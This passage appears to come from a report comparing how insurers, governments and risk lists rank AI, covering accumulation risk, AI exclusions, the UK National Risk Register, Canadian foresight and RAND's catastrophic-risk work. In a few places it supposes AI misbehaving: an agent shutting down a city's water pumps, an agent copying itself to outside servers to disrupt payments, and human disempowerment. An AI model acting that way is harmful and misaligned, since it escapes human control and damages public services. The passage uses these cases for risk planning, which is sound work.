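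Experts ranked AI as the top risk for the first time in the French insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), while the public ranked it second, behind climate change. Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts and 24,000 members of the public, who each ranked five of 20 risks by their potential impact over the next five to ten years. But L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of the experts came from AXA, so the expert ranking is largely a staff poll. AXA also changed the panel and the list of risks, which had 25 items the year before, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025). These changes could explain some of AI's rise from fourth to first.

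According to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026), AXA warned that events during the survey in May and June may have influenced the answers, such as heatwaves in western Europe and tension in the Middle East that raised energy prices. These events would be more likely to increase worry about climate and energy than about AI, so they don't explain AI's first place. Of the experts who chose AI, only 9 per cent thought the authorities were well prepared for it. The figure was 7 per cent in 2023 and 11 per cent in 2025, so it has hardly changed despite three years of public debate and the European Union's AI Act.

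*2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) reports a January survey of over 100 chief risk officers, chief actuaries and other senior people in insurance and finance. Each chose which of 17 risks would most affect their own organization. For 2026, 8 per cent chose AI, but 27 per cent chose it for three or more years ahead, making it the most common choice for that period.

The answers varied widely by employer. At consulting firms, 35 per cent of respondents chose AI for 2026, compared with only 6 per cent at life insurers. AI was not in the top five among property and casualty insurers, which cover buildings, cars, legal liability and the like. Bean and Hall explain that consulting firms sell software and services to the industry and feel AI's effects first. Consulting firms may also gain from clients' worries about AI. Their percentages fit a group of about 17 people, so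 the 35 per cent probably represents six respondents.

Bean and Hall also asked which two risks would do the most damage in combination, which is closer to the idea of polycrisis than ranking risks individually. A third of the first answers included AI. About 9 per cent of respondents paired it with cyber events and another 9 per cent with financial volatility. If respondents had chosen at random, each of the 136 possible pairs would have received less than 1 per cent. As with the Forum's map, respondents did not have to explain how the risks they paired would interact.

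| Edition | Allianz, business risks | AXA, experts | Actuaries, emerging risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14th | 4th | 3rd, then 1st at mid-year |
| 2024 | 12th | 4th | 1st |
| 2025 | 10th | 4th | 3rd |
| 2026 | 2nd | 1st | 1st |

Some of the movement in the rankings comes from changed labels. Before 2026, the actuaries ranked "disruptive technology", which is broader than AI. Allianz's 2025 edition listed "new technologies", with AI as an example, while its 2026 edition listed AI by name. People who worry about AI are more likely to choose an item called AI. The new label probably doesn't explain the whole jump of eight places, but Allianz doesn't estimate its effect.

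The reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, selects risks by scanning for new developments instead of taking a vote. Its *SONAR 2025* (2025) describes eight emerging risks, chosen for their novelty, pace of change or urgency. AI appears as an amplifier of insurance fraud, through deepfakes, and as a possible source of errors in health care, but it has no entry of its own. The 2024 edition had a separate entry on AI and rated its potential impact as high within three years, according to the trade publication Carrier Management. The change doesn't necessarily mean that Swiss Re became less worried, because a list of new risks has less room for one that is already well known. Bean and Hall suspect that climate change fell in the actuaries' ranking for the same reason.

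### Few claims so far

Allianz's *AI Risk*, published in July 2026, describes the claims situation as "relatively calm", with few confirmed AI losses. In November, Allianz's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026) reported that the company was tracking claims worth millions of euros, including accidents blamed on AI safety systems in cars and lawsuits by shareholders who said executives had misled them about AI. Allianz thought such cases could cost the industry around $100 million. Natural catastrophes have cost insurers about a thousand times as much in each of the last six years.

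The confirmed losses are certainly incomplete. If a caller with a forged voice persuades an accountant to transfer money, the company files a fraud claim, and nobody may ever establish whether AI made the voice. Allianz says other AI losses are hidden under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's leaders. dpa-AFX's *KI-bedingte Schäden wachsen rasant* reports that the present total is unknown. Allianz could learn more by investigating AI's part in a random sample of closed fraud and cyber claims. Some losses may also be wrongly attributed to AI, such as when a driver blames the car's AI for an accident that was the driver's fault.

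Allianz cites a rise in AI incidents as a sign of future losses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 (up 72 per cent) and 453 in 2025 (up 48 per cent). Wider use of AI could explain much of this growth, and many incidents never lead to an insurance claim.

IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes Allianz's four categories of loss involving AI. A direct AI loss is caused mainly by the AI system, such as when wrong advice costs a client money. In an AI-related loss, AI plays a part, but the problem lies with the people or rules around it, as in "AI washing", when executives exaggerate what their company's AI can do. An AI-accelerated loss happens when criminals use AI for fraud or hacking. In an AI-dependency loss, something else fails first, but the damage is greater because the company can no longer manage without its AI.

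AI could be an independent threat in the first category, although a human adviser might have made the same mistake. It amplifies the harm in a dependency loss, and it may be an amplifier, an accelerant or both in what Allianz calls an accelerated loss. AI washing fits none of these three roles well, because shareholders lose money over what executives said, regardless of what the AI did. Without AI, the same executives might have exaggerated something else. Allianz names AI washing as one of the most visible sources of claims so far, so some of the clearest AI losses are weak evidence that AI systems are dangerous.

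### A thousand policies and one fault

Insurers have also adopted the language of polycrisis. AXA (2023) titled its risk report *A world in polycrisis*, and Swiss Re wrote in the foreword to its 2024 report that "one crisis nourishes others", listing "risk accumulation" among the results. Accumulation risk is an insurer's exposure to many claims from one common cause, such as a hailstorm that damages a thousand roofs. It doesn't require failure to spread from one customer to the next.

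Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of producing one claim in a year. The insurer should expect 10 claims on average (1,000 × 0.01), whether or not the claims are connected. Connections between claims affect how far the total in a given year can depart from that average.

If each customer's system fails independently, the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 3.1, and measures the typical distance from the average. There will be between 7 and 13 claims in roughly three years out of four, and 20 or more claims less than once in 200 years.

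Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault that hits them all, which also has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. On average, the insurer gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is still 10 claims a year, but the variance is 1,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900 and the standard deviation is about 99.5.

Suppose each claim costs $1 million and each policy costs $15,000 a year, 50% more than the expected loss of $10,000. The insurer collects $15 million a year in premiums. If failures are independent, claims exceed premiums in about one year in 20, and a modest reserve would cover the difference. The shared fault produces $1 billion in claims, or nearly 67 years of premiums, which would bankrupt an insurer that started with ordinary reserves.

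Selling more policies makes independent failures easier to manage. The standard deviation would be 31 per cent of the expected number of claims with 1,000 policies, but only about 3 per cent with 100,000. With the shared fault, the standard deviation stays at almost ten times the expected number however many policies the insurer sells, and the possible bill grows with each one.

Real customers face both independent and shared failures. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 0.9 per cent chance a year of an independent claim, and a fault that hits them all has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year. Only a tenth of the expected claims come from the shared fault, but the standard deviation is about 31 claims, ten times what it would be if all failures were independent. In 999 years out of 1,000, the insurer would see around nine claims and no sign of the shared fault.

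The small number of AI claims is therefore compatible with a serious accumulation risk. If the chance of a shared fault were 1 per cent every year, an insurer would still have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years (0.99 to the power of ten). But almost no quiet decade would count as evidence against this argument, and the same is true of the Cascade Institute's claim about triggers. The concern has to rest on other evidence, mainly about how many customers share the same systems and how those systems fail.

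### A few models, many customers

Shared suppliers, which Collins described among Canadian banks, are also common elsewhere. Allianz says companies in nearly every industry are adopting AI systems at the same time, and that many of these systems use the same language models, training data, cloud services and data centres. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) also identifies reliance on a few cloud and AI providers as a source of accumulation risk, but neither statement includes an estimate of how likely a shared fault is.

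The insurer in the example could reduce its exposure by spreading its 1,000 policies across customers who use different models. In the table, each model has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that hits all its users, and the models fail independently.

| How the policies are spread | Expected claims | Standard deviation | What a bad year looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unconnected systems | 10 | 3.1 | 20 or more claims, less than once in 200 years |
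| 10 models, 100 policies each | 10 | 31.5 | 100 or more claims, about once in 10 years |
| 4 models, 250 policies each | 10 | 49.7 | 250 or more claims, about once in 25 years |
| 1 model, 1,000 policies | 10 | 99.5 | 1,000 claims, once in 100 years |

Spreading the policies over four models halves the standard deviation. Bad years come about four times as often, but the insurer may be able to survive 250 claims when 1,000 would ruin it. The benefit depends on the models failing independently. If all four run on the same cloud service, an outage there affects every customer at once, as in the last row.

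Insurers limit the number of claims from a single flood by not insuring too many houses in one valley. This is harder to do for AI because it is harder to tell which customers depend on the same model. A bank in Toronto and a hospital in Tokyo may rely on the same one through different software suppliers without knowing it. To find out, an insurer would have to ask about its customers' suppliers, and probably about the suppliers' suppliers, then ask again whenever one of them changed models.

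Reinsurance is the usual protection against losses too large for one insurer. Swiss Re says in *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* that it helps insurers manage the accumulation of risk as they sell more cyber cover. Reinsurance works well for a storm in one region because premiums from elsewhere help pay the claims. But if the same AI fault hit customers in many countries, the reinsurer would get large claims from many insurers at once.

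The example is deliberately extreme, and a real fault would probably do less damage. One customer might use the model to draft emails and another to approve loans, so the same fault would cost them very different amounts. Some customers' staff would notice the error, and the developer might withdraw a bad update within hours. Policies also limit payouts, and business interruption cover often starts only after a waiting period.

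A fault that goes unnoticed for a long time could defeat several of these protections. If a popular hiring tool unfairly rejected older applicants for two years before anyone noticed, every employer that used it could face claims from that whole period, and withdrawing the tool wouldn't undo them.

The best-known loss figure for a shared digital failure comes from a cyberattack scenario. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled an attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years. Insurers' losses would be much smaller. The scenario didn't depend on AI, so it indicates how costly a shared failure could be but not how much AI adds to the risk.

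### Policies that never mention AI

Insurers have already had an expensive lesson from "silent cyber", which is cover for cyber losses under policies that never mentioned them. In 2017 the NotPetya malware crippled computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under property insurance that had been priced for fires and storms. Some insurers argued that their exclusion for acts of war applied because governments had blamed the attack on Russia, but courts in New Jersey ruled against them.

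Existing policies can end up covering AI losses in the same way. Carrier Management's account of Swiss Re's 2024 report gives several examples. A manufacturer might claim for business interruption if an AI malfunction stops its factory. A professional whose AI research tool gives bad advice could face a claim from a client, and directors could face one for failing to supervise the technology. Biased hiring software could lead to discrimination claims against employers. Insurers could be sued if their AI tools misjudge applicants.

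One fault could trigger several of these policies at once. Suppose an update to widely used accounting software makes companies' debts look smaller than they are. Clients sue their accountants, shareholders sue the directors, and a bank has to stop lending while it checks its records. An insurer that set separate limits for professional, directors' and business interruption insurance could still have to pay all three sets of claims.

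Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) from general liability cover. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that would remove almost any use of AI from directors' and professional liability cover.

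AI exclusions are harder to apply than to write. The insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, and Allianz says AI's involvement is often difficult or impossible to prove. A narrow clause about harm caused by AI might also miss a dependency loss, in which a power cut or flood came first. A broad clause could remove much of a policy's value, because so much ordinary software now contains some AI.

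An exclusion also leaves the loss with the customer. If a shared fault hits a thousand uninsured companies, some may go bankrupt and fail to pay their suppliers and banks. Insurers could therefore reduce their own accumulation risk while increasing systemic risk in the economy. Cover would make the economy safer only if insurers could pay the claims.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re, another large reinsurer, has offered insurance that pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, for losses caused by faulty chatbots and other AI tools. Such policies make it clear that AI is covered and give the insurer a reason to test the system before setting a price. But testing one customer's system doesn't reveal how many other customers' systems would fail at the same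 time.

### What insurers gain from fear of AI

Insurers sell protection, so they can profit when customers worry. Swiss Re says AI may make it necessary to double current average cyber insurance limits in some cases, and the same passage describes where the market could grow. Insurance-Canada.ca's *AI investment boom, geopolitical fragmentation reshape insurance landscape* reports that Swiss Re expects global premium growth after inflation to slow from 3.9 per cent in 2025 to 1.3 per cent in 2026, so new sources of business would be welcome. Swiss Re's chief economist sees "entirely new pools of risk" in AI infrastructure, energy and supply chains.

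This interest favours dangers that are frightening enough to sell policies but still insurable. It may be one reason insurers write so much about lawsuits, fraud and business interruption, and so little about people losing control of AI. A simpler reason is that insurers study what their contracts cover, and no contract would be much use after a disaster on that scale.

Insurers also have reasons to play down AI's risks. Swiss Re Institute expects data centres and their power supplies to support demand for insurance in the near term. Insurers use AI themselves, and Allianz is exploring AI agents for underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and at what price. An insurer that relies on AI to cut its own costs may be slow to tell customers that AI is unsafe.

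The prospect of losing money is an insurer's strongest incentive to judge risk accurately. An insurer that charges too little loses money on claims, and one that charges too much can lose customers to competitors. This incentive works well for car accidents, which happen every day, but badly for a shared fault that might come once in a century, because an insurer that ignores the danger can charge less and look successful for decades.

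Allianz's admission that confirmed losses are few deserves more trust than its forecast that they will increase substantially. The admission is based on the company's own claims data and doesn't help it sell insurance. The forecast may well be right, since more companies are using AI for more important work, but Allianz supports it mainly with incident counts and the general observation that losses lag behind the adoption of a technology.

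The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose members do not sell insurance, makes the effect of AI and other technology on insurers' cyber resilience one of three main themes for its monitoring in 2026 in its *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid year update* (2026). The others are economic risks to life insurers and the ways geopolitical risk reaches other insurers. Supervisors have good reason to look at insurers' own systems, because a failure in an AI model that an insurer shares with its customers could disable its claims department just as their claims arrive.

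## Government foresight and national risk assessments

Governments publish risk assessments partly because they have to deal with the damage even from risks that insurers exclude. Officials use the assessments to decide which department is responsible for each risk and what it should prepare. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have each treated AI differently in this work. Canada's foresight centre had AI scored for likelihood and impact, the British government deliberately gives it no score, and researchers working for the American government found too little evidence to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

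### Megatrends, acute risks and chronic risks

A megatrend is a long-term direction of change, such as population ageing. It usually brings both benefits and harms, and no single decision is likely to stop it. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines an acute risk as a discrete event that requires a sudden emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI.

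Acute and chronic risks resemble the Cascade Institute's triggers and stresses, but an acute risk must be serious enough to need an emergency response, whereas a trigger can be trivial in itself. Governments distinguish acute from chronic risks largely to assign responsibilities, while the institute uses its terms to explain how a crisis starts.

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run its pumps, and the agent shuts them down across a city to save electricity. If the government had classified this as an acute risk, a department would have described the worst plausible version, estimated its likelihood and arranged for water tankers. If it had classified AI as a chronic risk, officials would have spent the previous years studying how much utilities depend on AI and whether enough engineers could still run the pumps by hand. That work might have prevented the failure, but it wouldn't have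 provided emergency water. If the government had treated AI only as a megatrend, every department would have thought about how AI might change its work, and perhaps none would have felt responsible for the pumps.

| AI filed as | Main question | Who usually acts | What they prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatrend | How might AI change the country? | Every department, often without a clear lead | Policies that would work in several futures |
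| Acute risk | How likely and how harmful is one event? | The department that owns the risk, with emergency planners | Response plans, stockpiles and exercises |
| Chronic risk | How does AI weaken or change other systems? | Policy teams and regulators | Research, rules, training and monitoring |

### Canada's survey of disruptions

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), a report by the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, includes "Artificial intelligence runs wild" among 35 events or conditions that could disrupt the country. Around 500 officials, foresight experts and others rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and estimated when it could happen. The AI disruption ranked sixth for likelihood and impact combined, tenth for likelihood alone and outside the top ten for impact. Respondents estimated that it could happen in about six years,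 or around 2030. The report shows the average scores only as positions on a chart, where all 35 disruptions are above 2 on both scales.

AI could rank higher overall than for likelihood or impact alone because the combined ranking favours disruptions that score fairly high on both. World war ranked first for impact but was not in the top ten for likelihood or overall. A mental health crisis ranked eighth for likelihood but was not in the top ten for impact or overall. Policy Horizons put world war on a separate list of eight "underanticipated" disruptions, reasoning that people sometimes think a disaster is improbable because they find it hard to imagine.

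In "Artificial intelligence runs wild", Policy Horizons describes a world where AI develops rapidly and is everywhere, society can't keep up, and few people understand where and how others use it. This is much milder than the title, which suggests machines beyond human control. Many people would say that it has already happened, so the six-year estimate is hard to interpret. Policy Horizons also mentions companies that cut corners to compete, biased decisions, pressure on energy and water, and AI that exploits weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Only the last of these could clearly make AI an independent threat, and only if nobody had instructed it to attack.

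AI also contributes to the top-ranked disruption, in which people can't tell what is true. Respondents expected this disruption in only three years, and its description includes a flood of content made by people and AI. AI's own rank therefore leaves out some of the harm that respondents may associate with it, as in the World Economic Forum's survey.

Policy Horizons studied how disruptions connect by choosing seven in advance and asking which two others would become more likely if each one happened. It reports a cluster of six: AI, cyberattacks on infrastructure, the loss of shared truth, the breakdown of democracy, overwhelmed emergency services and rule by billionaires. It warns that these could form feedback loops and a "perfect storm", and that the connections make each disruption more likely than its individual score indicates.

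This last claim doesn't follow. Respondents rated how likely each disruption was to happen for any reason, so they should already have included the chance that another one would set it off. The connections mainly affect how likely the disruptions are to happen together. If two unconnected disruptions each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance of both is 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). If neither ever happens without the other, the chance of both is 30 per cent, but each is still only 30 per cent likely. Policy Horizons also says that its links don't imply cause and effect, which a feedback loop requires.

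The chance of several disruptions at once still matters to planners. One department might have a good plan for a cyberattack, another for a disaster and a third for a wave of forged videos, yet all three might rely on the same small team of computer specialists. Policy Horizons gives officials a list of questions that could expose this problem, such as who else is preparing and what would happen if several disruptions coincided. It doesn't recommend particular AI policies.

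Policy Horizons Canada returned to the subject in *Foresight on AI policy considerations* (2025), which offers ten insights into what could shape AI's abilities and use. This paper comes closer to treating AI as a megatrend, because it assumes that AI will keep changing and examines how. It warns that the technology could develop too fast for decision makers to keep up.

### Why AI has no score in the British register

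The UK has published a National Risk Register since 2008, and Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in it in 2023. That year the government left chronic risks off the main list, saying that they needed a separate process and that emergency planners would find the register easier to use without them.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials describe each as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, a department or other public body is responsible for each risk and must assess its likelihood and impact. Panels of outside experts then challenge the results.

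| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Officials assess likelihood over the next two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and over the next five years for all others. For example, a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

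Each UK likelihood score stands for a range of probabilities, such as 1 to 5 per cent for a score of 3, so a sceptic can argue that a particular score is wrong. This is harder with the Canadian scale, where a 3 only means the middle of the scale, or with the Forum's.

AI has no score for likelihood or impact because the UK Government classes it as a chronic risk, but it can still affect the scores of acute risks. The government says AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster, more efficient and easier for new attackers to launch, so AI is both an accelerant and an amplifier. Defence Online (2026) reports that AI is making these attacks more sophisticated and more common. It also reports that the government added seven risks in the 2026 edition.

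Some of the new risks could easily involve AI, though their names don't mention it. One is a "digital resilience failure", modelled on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 and rated 4 for both likelihood and impact. An AI fault could cause a similar failure. Another is interference in democracy, which could include making the information people find online worse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

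At every update, the owner of an acute risk must also provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it and make it worse. This is probably the most useful rule in the British system, because it requires the officials who would handle a water shortage to think about AI instead of leaving it to technology specialists. But the published scores are too coarse to show AI's effect. For example, an attack would still score 4 for likelihood if AI raised its chance from 6 to 24 per cent.

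The different time periods would create another problem if the government scored an AI accident. An agent that damaged a network without anyone intending it would presumably count as non-malicious, so officials would look five years ahead. The government uses two years for malicious risks because they can change much more quickly, but AI changes quickly too. An accident with a 1.5 per cent chance each year has about a 3 per cent chance over two years, which would score 3, and about a 7 per cent chance over five, which would score 4.

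### A separate analysis for slow dangers

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It gives none of them a probability, because the government thinks such estimates work less well for systemic and lasting problems. This is reasonable for AI, which already affects society, so the uncertainty is about how much and in what ways. Instead of estimating probabilities, officials reviewed existing evidence, used scenarios and workshops to explore possible futures, and mapped how the risks affect one another.

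The government's diagram links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the power of global technology companies and harm to vulnerable people. The other two, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, are acute. In these links, AI mainly amplifies the other risks. For instance, it could make criminals harder to detect, make frauds more convincing or help someone design a biological weapon.

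The chapter on AI also warns of an arms race that would make it harder for countries to agree on how to prevent misuse. It notes that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it doesn't discuss people losing control of AI or a war that starts with a false warning.

In the analysis as a whole, threats from other states had the most connections, followed by a tie between terrorism, cyber security and climate change. AI wasn't among these four, but in the Cascade Institute's report of the same year, it tied with climate heating for the most systems affected. The institute counted effects on nine broad systems, while the British officials counted links between individual risks, and this difference in method may explain much of the gap in AI's ranking.

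The government's method has an advantage over the Cascade Institute's diagrams because it allows for links that reduce a risk. The government gives the example that AI and engineering biology could together help design new vaccines. However, all seven links in AI's own diagram are harmful, and the benefits appear in a separate list, so a reader who saw just the diagram would think that AI has only harmful effects.

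Most of the government's examples of ways to reduce AI's risks are institutions, such as the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems and advises officials, and an AI security research laboratory. None of the examples restricts what AI companies may do. The government warns that the examples may not represent current policy.

The more practical advice is an exercise for businesses and other organizations. Staff choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which the risks combine. They keep the most challenging scenario, trace its consequences from one year ahead to 20 or more, and then decide what to change. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Firms try to hire more security staff, but there aren't enough skilled people, so many firms remain exposed. Each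 step has a clear mechanism, and a firm can check whether the scenario applies by looking at how long its security vacancies stay open.

### Who plans for a loss of control

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a parliamentary question from February 2026 about whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis answered that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He didn't promise to add any to the national register, and the government's summary of changes in the July edition doesn't mention any.

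It makes sense to keep technical expertise in the science department, but the department also wants AI to produce economic growth, so it may be reluctant to dwell on the worst outcomes. Emergency planners who rely on the national register are also less likely to rehearse a scenario that appears in another department's document instead.

The government could argue that it doesn't need separate plans for AI because it prepares for the consequences that many risks share. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent cut the power. This argument is strong for recovery but weaker for stopping the damage. If an AI agent were still attacking the grid, officials would need information that plans for a storm wouldn't include, such as who could shut the agent down, whether copies were running elsewhere and how to reach a company that might be abroad.

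It would also be hard to estimate the likelihood of a loss of control over AI. But the register already scores a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies at 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake, so officials can't have based the likelihood score on how often it happens. They could score a loss of control in the same way if they described a specific enough event, such as an AI agent that copies itself to outside servers and disrupts a payment system for three days.

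### Five futures with AI as the driver

The British government also treats AI as a direction of change. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates scenarios from 2023. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five new scenarios range from one in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected to one in which AI takes off. In the latter, the economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs and AI poses "severe risks".

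AI is central to this exercise but secondary in the United Nations' scenarios. The exercise therefore can't show whether AI matters more than climate change or war, but it can show whether a policy depends on one assumption about how AI will develop. A retraining programme designed for 50,000 people a year might work well if AI progressed slowly and fail if two million people lost their jobs at once. Publishing employment statistics faster would be useful in either case.

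The scenarios aren't a statement of policy, so no department has to act on them. The government developed the first set in 2023 but didn't publish it until April 2025, a long delay for scenarios that extended only to 2030.

### RAND on AI as a catastrophe and a contributor

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, an American research organization. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and rapid climate change. Its conclusions aren't necessarily the department's official opinion.

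The law defines existential risk more narrowly than many writers do, covering only outcomes that would result in human extinction (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). If AI systems permanently took power from people but left them alive, that wouldn't count. It could still be a global catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could significantly harm or set back civilization on a global scale.

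RAND concludes that AI amplifies existing catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could also cause a catastrophe directly. It could destabilize society, government, the economy and critical infrastructure, and might lead to human disempowerment, in which people lose their say over what happens to them. RAND's chart of the evidence lists AI's effects on existing risks separately from "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning highly capable AI whose goals conflict with people's.

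Willis and colleagues don't score the likelihood or impact of a catastrophe involving AI. They call the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and say it depends partly on what people decide about AI safety and use. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. In their view, the risk seems to be rising over the next decade, but they can't say confidently by how much.

RAND's researchers have better evidence for volcanic supereruptions than for AI. Past eruptions left traces in rock and ice, so the researchers can estimate that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, or has roughly a 0.007 per cent chance each year. Nuclear war is less predictable, and the estimates they cite for this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent. A range that wide is hardly more useful to a planner than having no number, which is what RAND offers for AI.

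The evidence on AI has improved since 2024, but laboratory tests like those the UN's scientific panel cites don't show how often a disaster would follow, so RAND's conclusion about likelihood still seems right.

RAND's options for reducing AI's risks apply mainly to developers and users. Developers could make systems safer or pause development until safety protocols exist. Users could keep people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitor systems after release, and keep the ability to change them or restore an earlier version. RAND lists these as possibilities and does not recommend a pause.

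RAND, however, writes "not applicable" for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe, because it is so uncertain how one might happen and what would result. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that AI amplifies other dangers. If someone used AI to design a virus, people would still need the faster vaccines that RAND recommends for pandemics. If AI helped start a nuclear war, the food and medical stockpiles that RAND suggests for nuclear war would still save lives. RAND's answer is more convincing for disempowerment, since stockpiles would not help people regain their power.

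The researchers' general recommendations also have conflicting implications for AI. They advise governments to develop plans for risks with adequate evidence, which would give AI a lower priority than asteroids. But they also call for federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty, and for planning that accounts for uncertainty that can't be removed. The second approach suits AI better. A government doesn't need to know the chance of a disaster before requiring that operators be able to switch off an AI system that runs a power grid, because that ability would also help with ordinary faults.

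RAND has since surveyed 24 American experts on which safeguards might work against harms from AI, including cyberattacks, misuse of biological weapons and loss of human control (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel usually answers in several rounds and can revise its views after seeing the group's earlier answers. This method can identify the laws and policies that specialists find most promising, but finding out whether the specialists are right would take tests, exercises and incident records.

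## AI's rank across the lists and what a rank measures

In lists published in 2026, AI ranks anywhere from first among AXA's experts to 30th in the World Economic Forum's two-year ranking. Much of this spread comes from what each organization asks and how it words the AI item. Wording matters even more in Eurasia Group's Top Risks and the Doomsday Clock, which small groups of specialists decide without a poll.

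### Eurasia Group and the Doomsday Clock

Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, lists ten risks every January. *The Top Risks of 2025* (2025) describes the list as a forecast of the political risks most likely to play out over the year. The firm's president, Ian Bremmer, and chairman, Cliff Kupchan, write the report.

Eurasia Group ranked AI third in 2023, fourth in 2024 and eighth in both 2025 and 2026. It made a different prediction each year, so the lower rank doesn't necessarily mean that it became less worried about AI. "Weapons of Mass Disruption" (2023) forecast that AI would erode social trust, strengthen demagogues and disrupt markets. "Ungoverned AI" (2024) predicted that the technology would advance faster than regulation. "AI unbound" (2025) predicted that the damage would multiply as governments chose lighter rules.

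The 2026 entry, "AI eats its users", is about the pressure on AI companies to make money. Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) expect investment in AI to exceed $3 trillion by 2030 and say AI revenue must grow roughly tenfold to justify current spending. They predict that this pressure will lead some companies to copy social media by attracting users with a cheap service, locking them in and then exploiting them. For example, a chatbot could use what it had learned about someone's insecurities to recommend products, and the user couldn't tell whether the recommendations were advertising.

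The evidence offered that young people already rely on chatbots is a survey in which 42 per cent of American high-school students said they or their friends used AI for companionship. But one user with several friends could account for several of those answers, and the figure doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

Bremmer and Kupchan call the AI boom "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created", yet they rank AI below falling prices in China. This is consistent, because the ranking covers only one year and they don't expect AI to replace workers on a mass scale that soon.

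The Doomsday Clock represents how close humanity is to global catastrophe, or midnight, but doesn't rank individual risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit publisher, has used it since 1947. A board of experts sets the time after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. The reasons included AI, disinformation, expiring nuclear treaties and climate change (University of Chicago, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026). The Bulletin doesn't say how much of the four-second change is due to AI, and the time doesn't correspond to any probability.

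In its section on technology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) warns that commanders could rely too heavily on AI when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, and that someone could use AI to design a new pathogen. It adds that AI could speed up the corruption of information, making nuclear war, pandemics and climate change harder to deal with. In these examples, AI worsens other risks or speeds them up.

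### The lists side by side

The table shows AI's position in each list. Few publishers name a role for AI, so the role column is based on the harms they describe. An asterisk means the AI item was worded differently from the 2026 version, and a dash means there was no edition or no comparable result. For the United Nations, the years are those of the surveys.

| List | Question and time horizon | Who decides | AI's role | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
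|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Severity, two years | Experts in its network | Mainly amplifier | 32nd of 32* | 29th of 34 | 31st of 33 | 30th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum | Severity, ten years | Same | Same | Top 26* | 6th | 6th | 5th |
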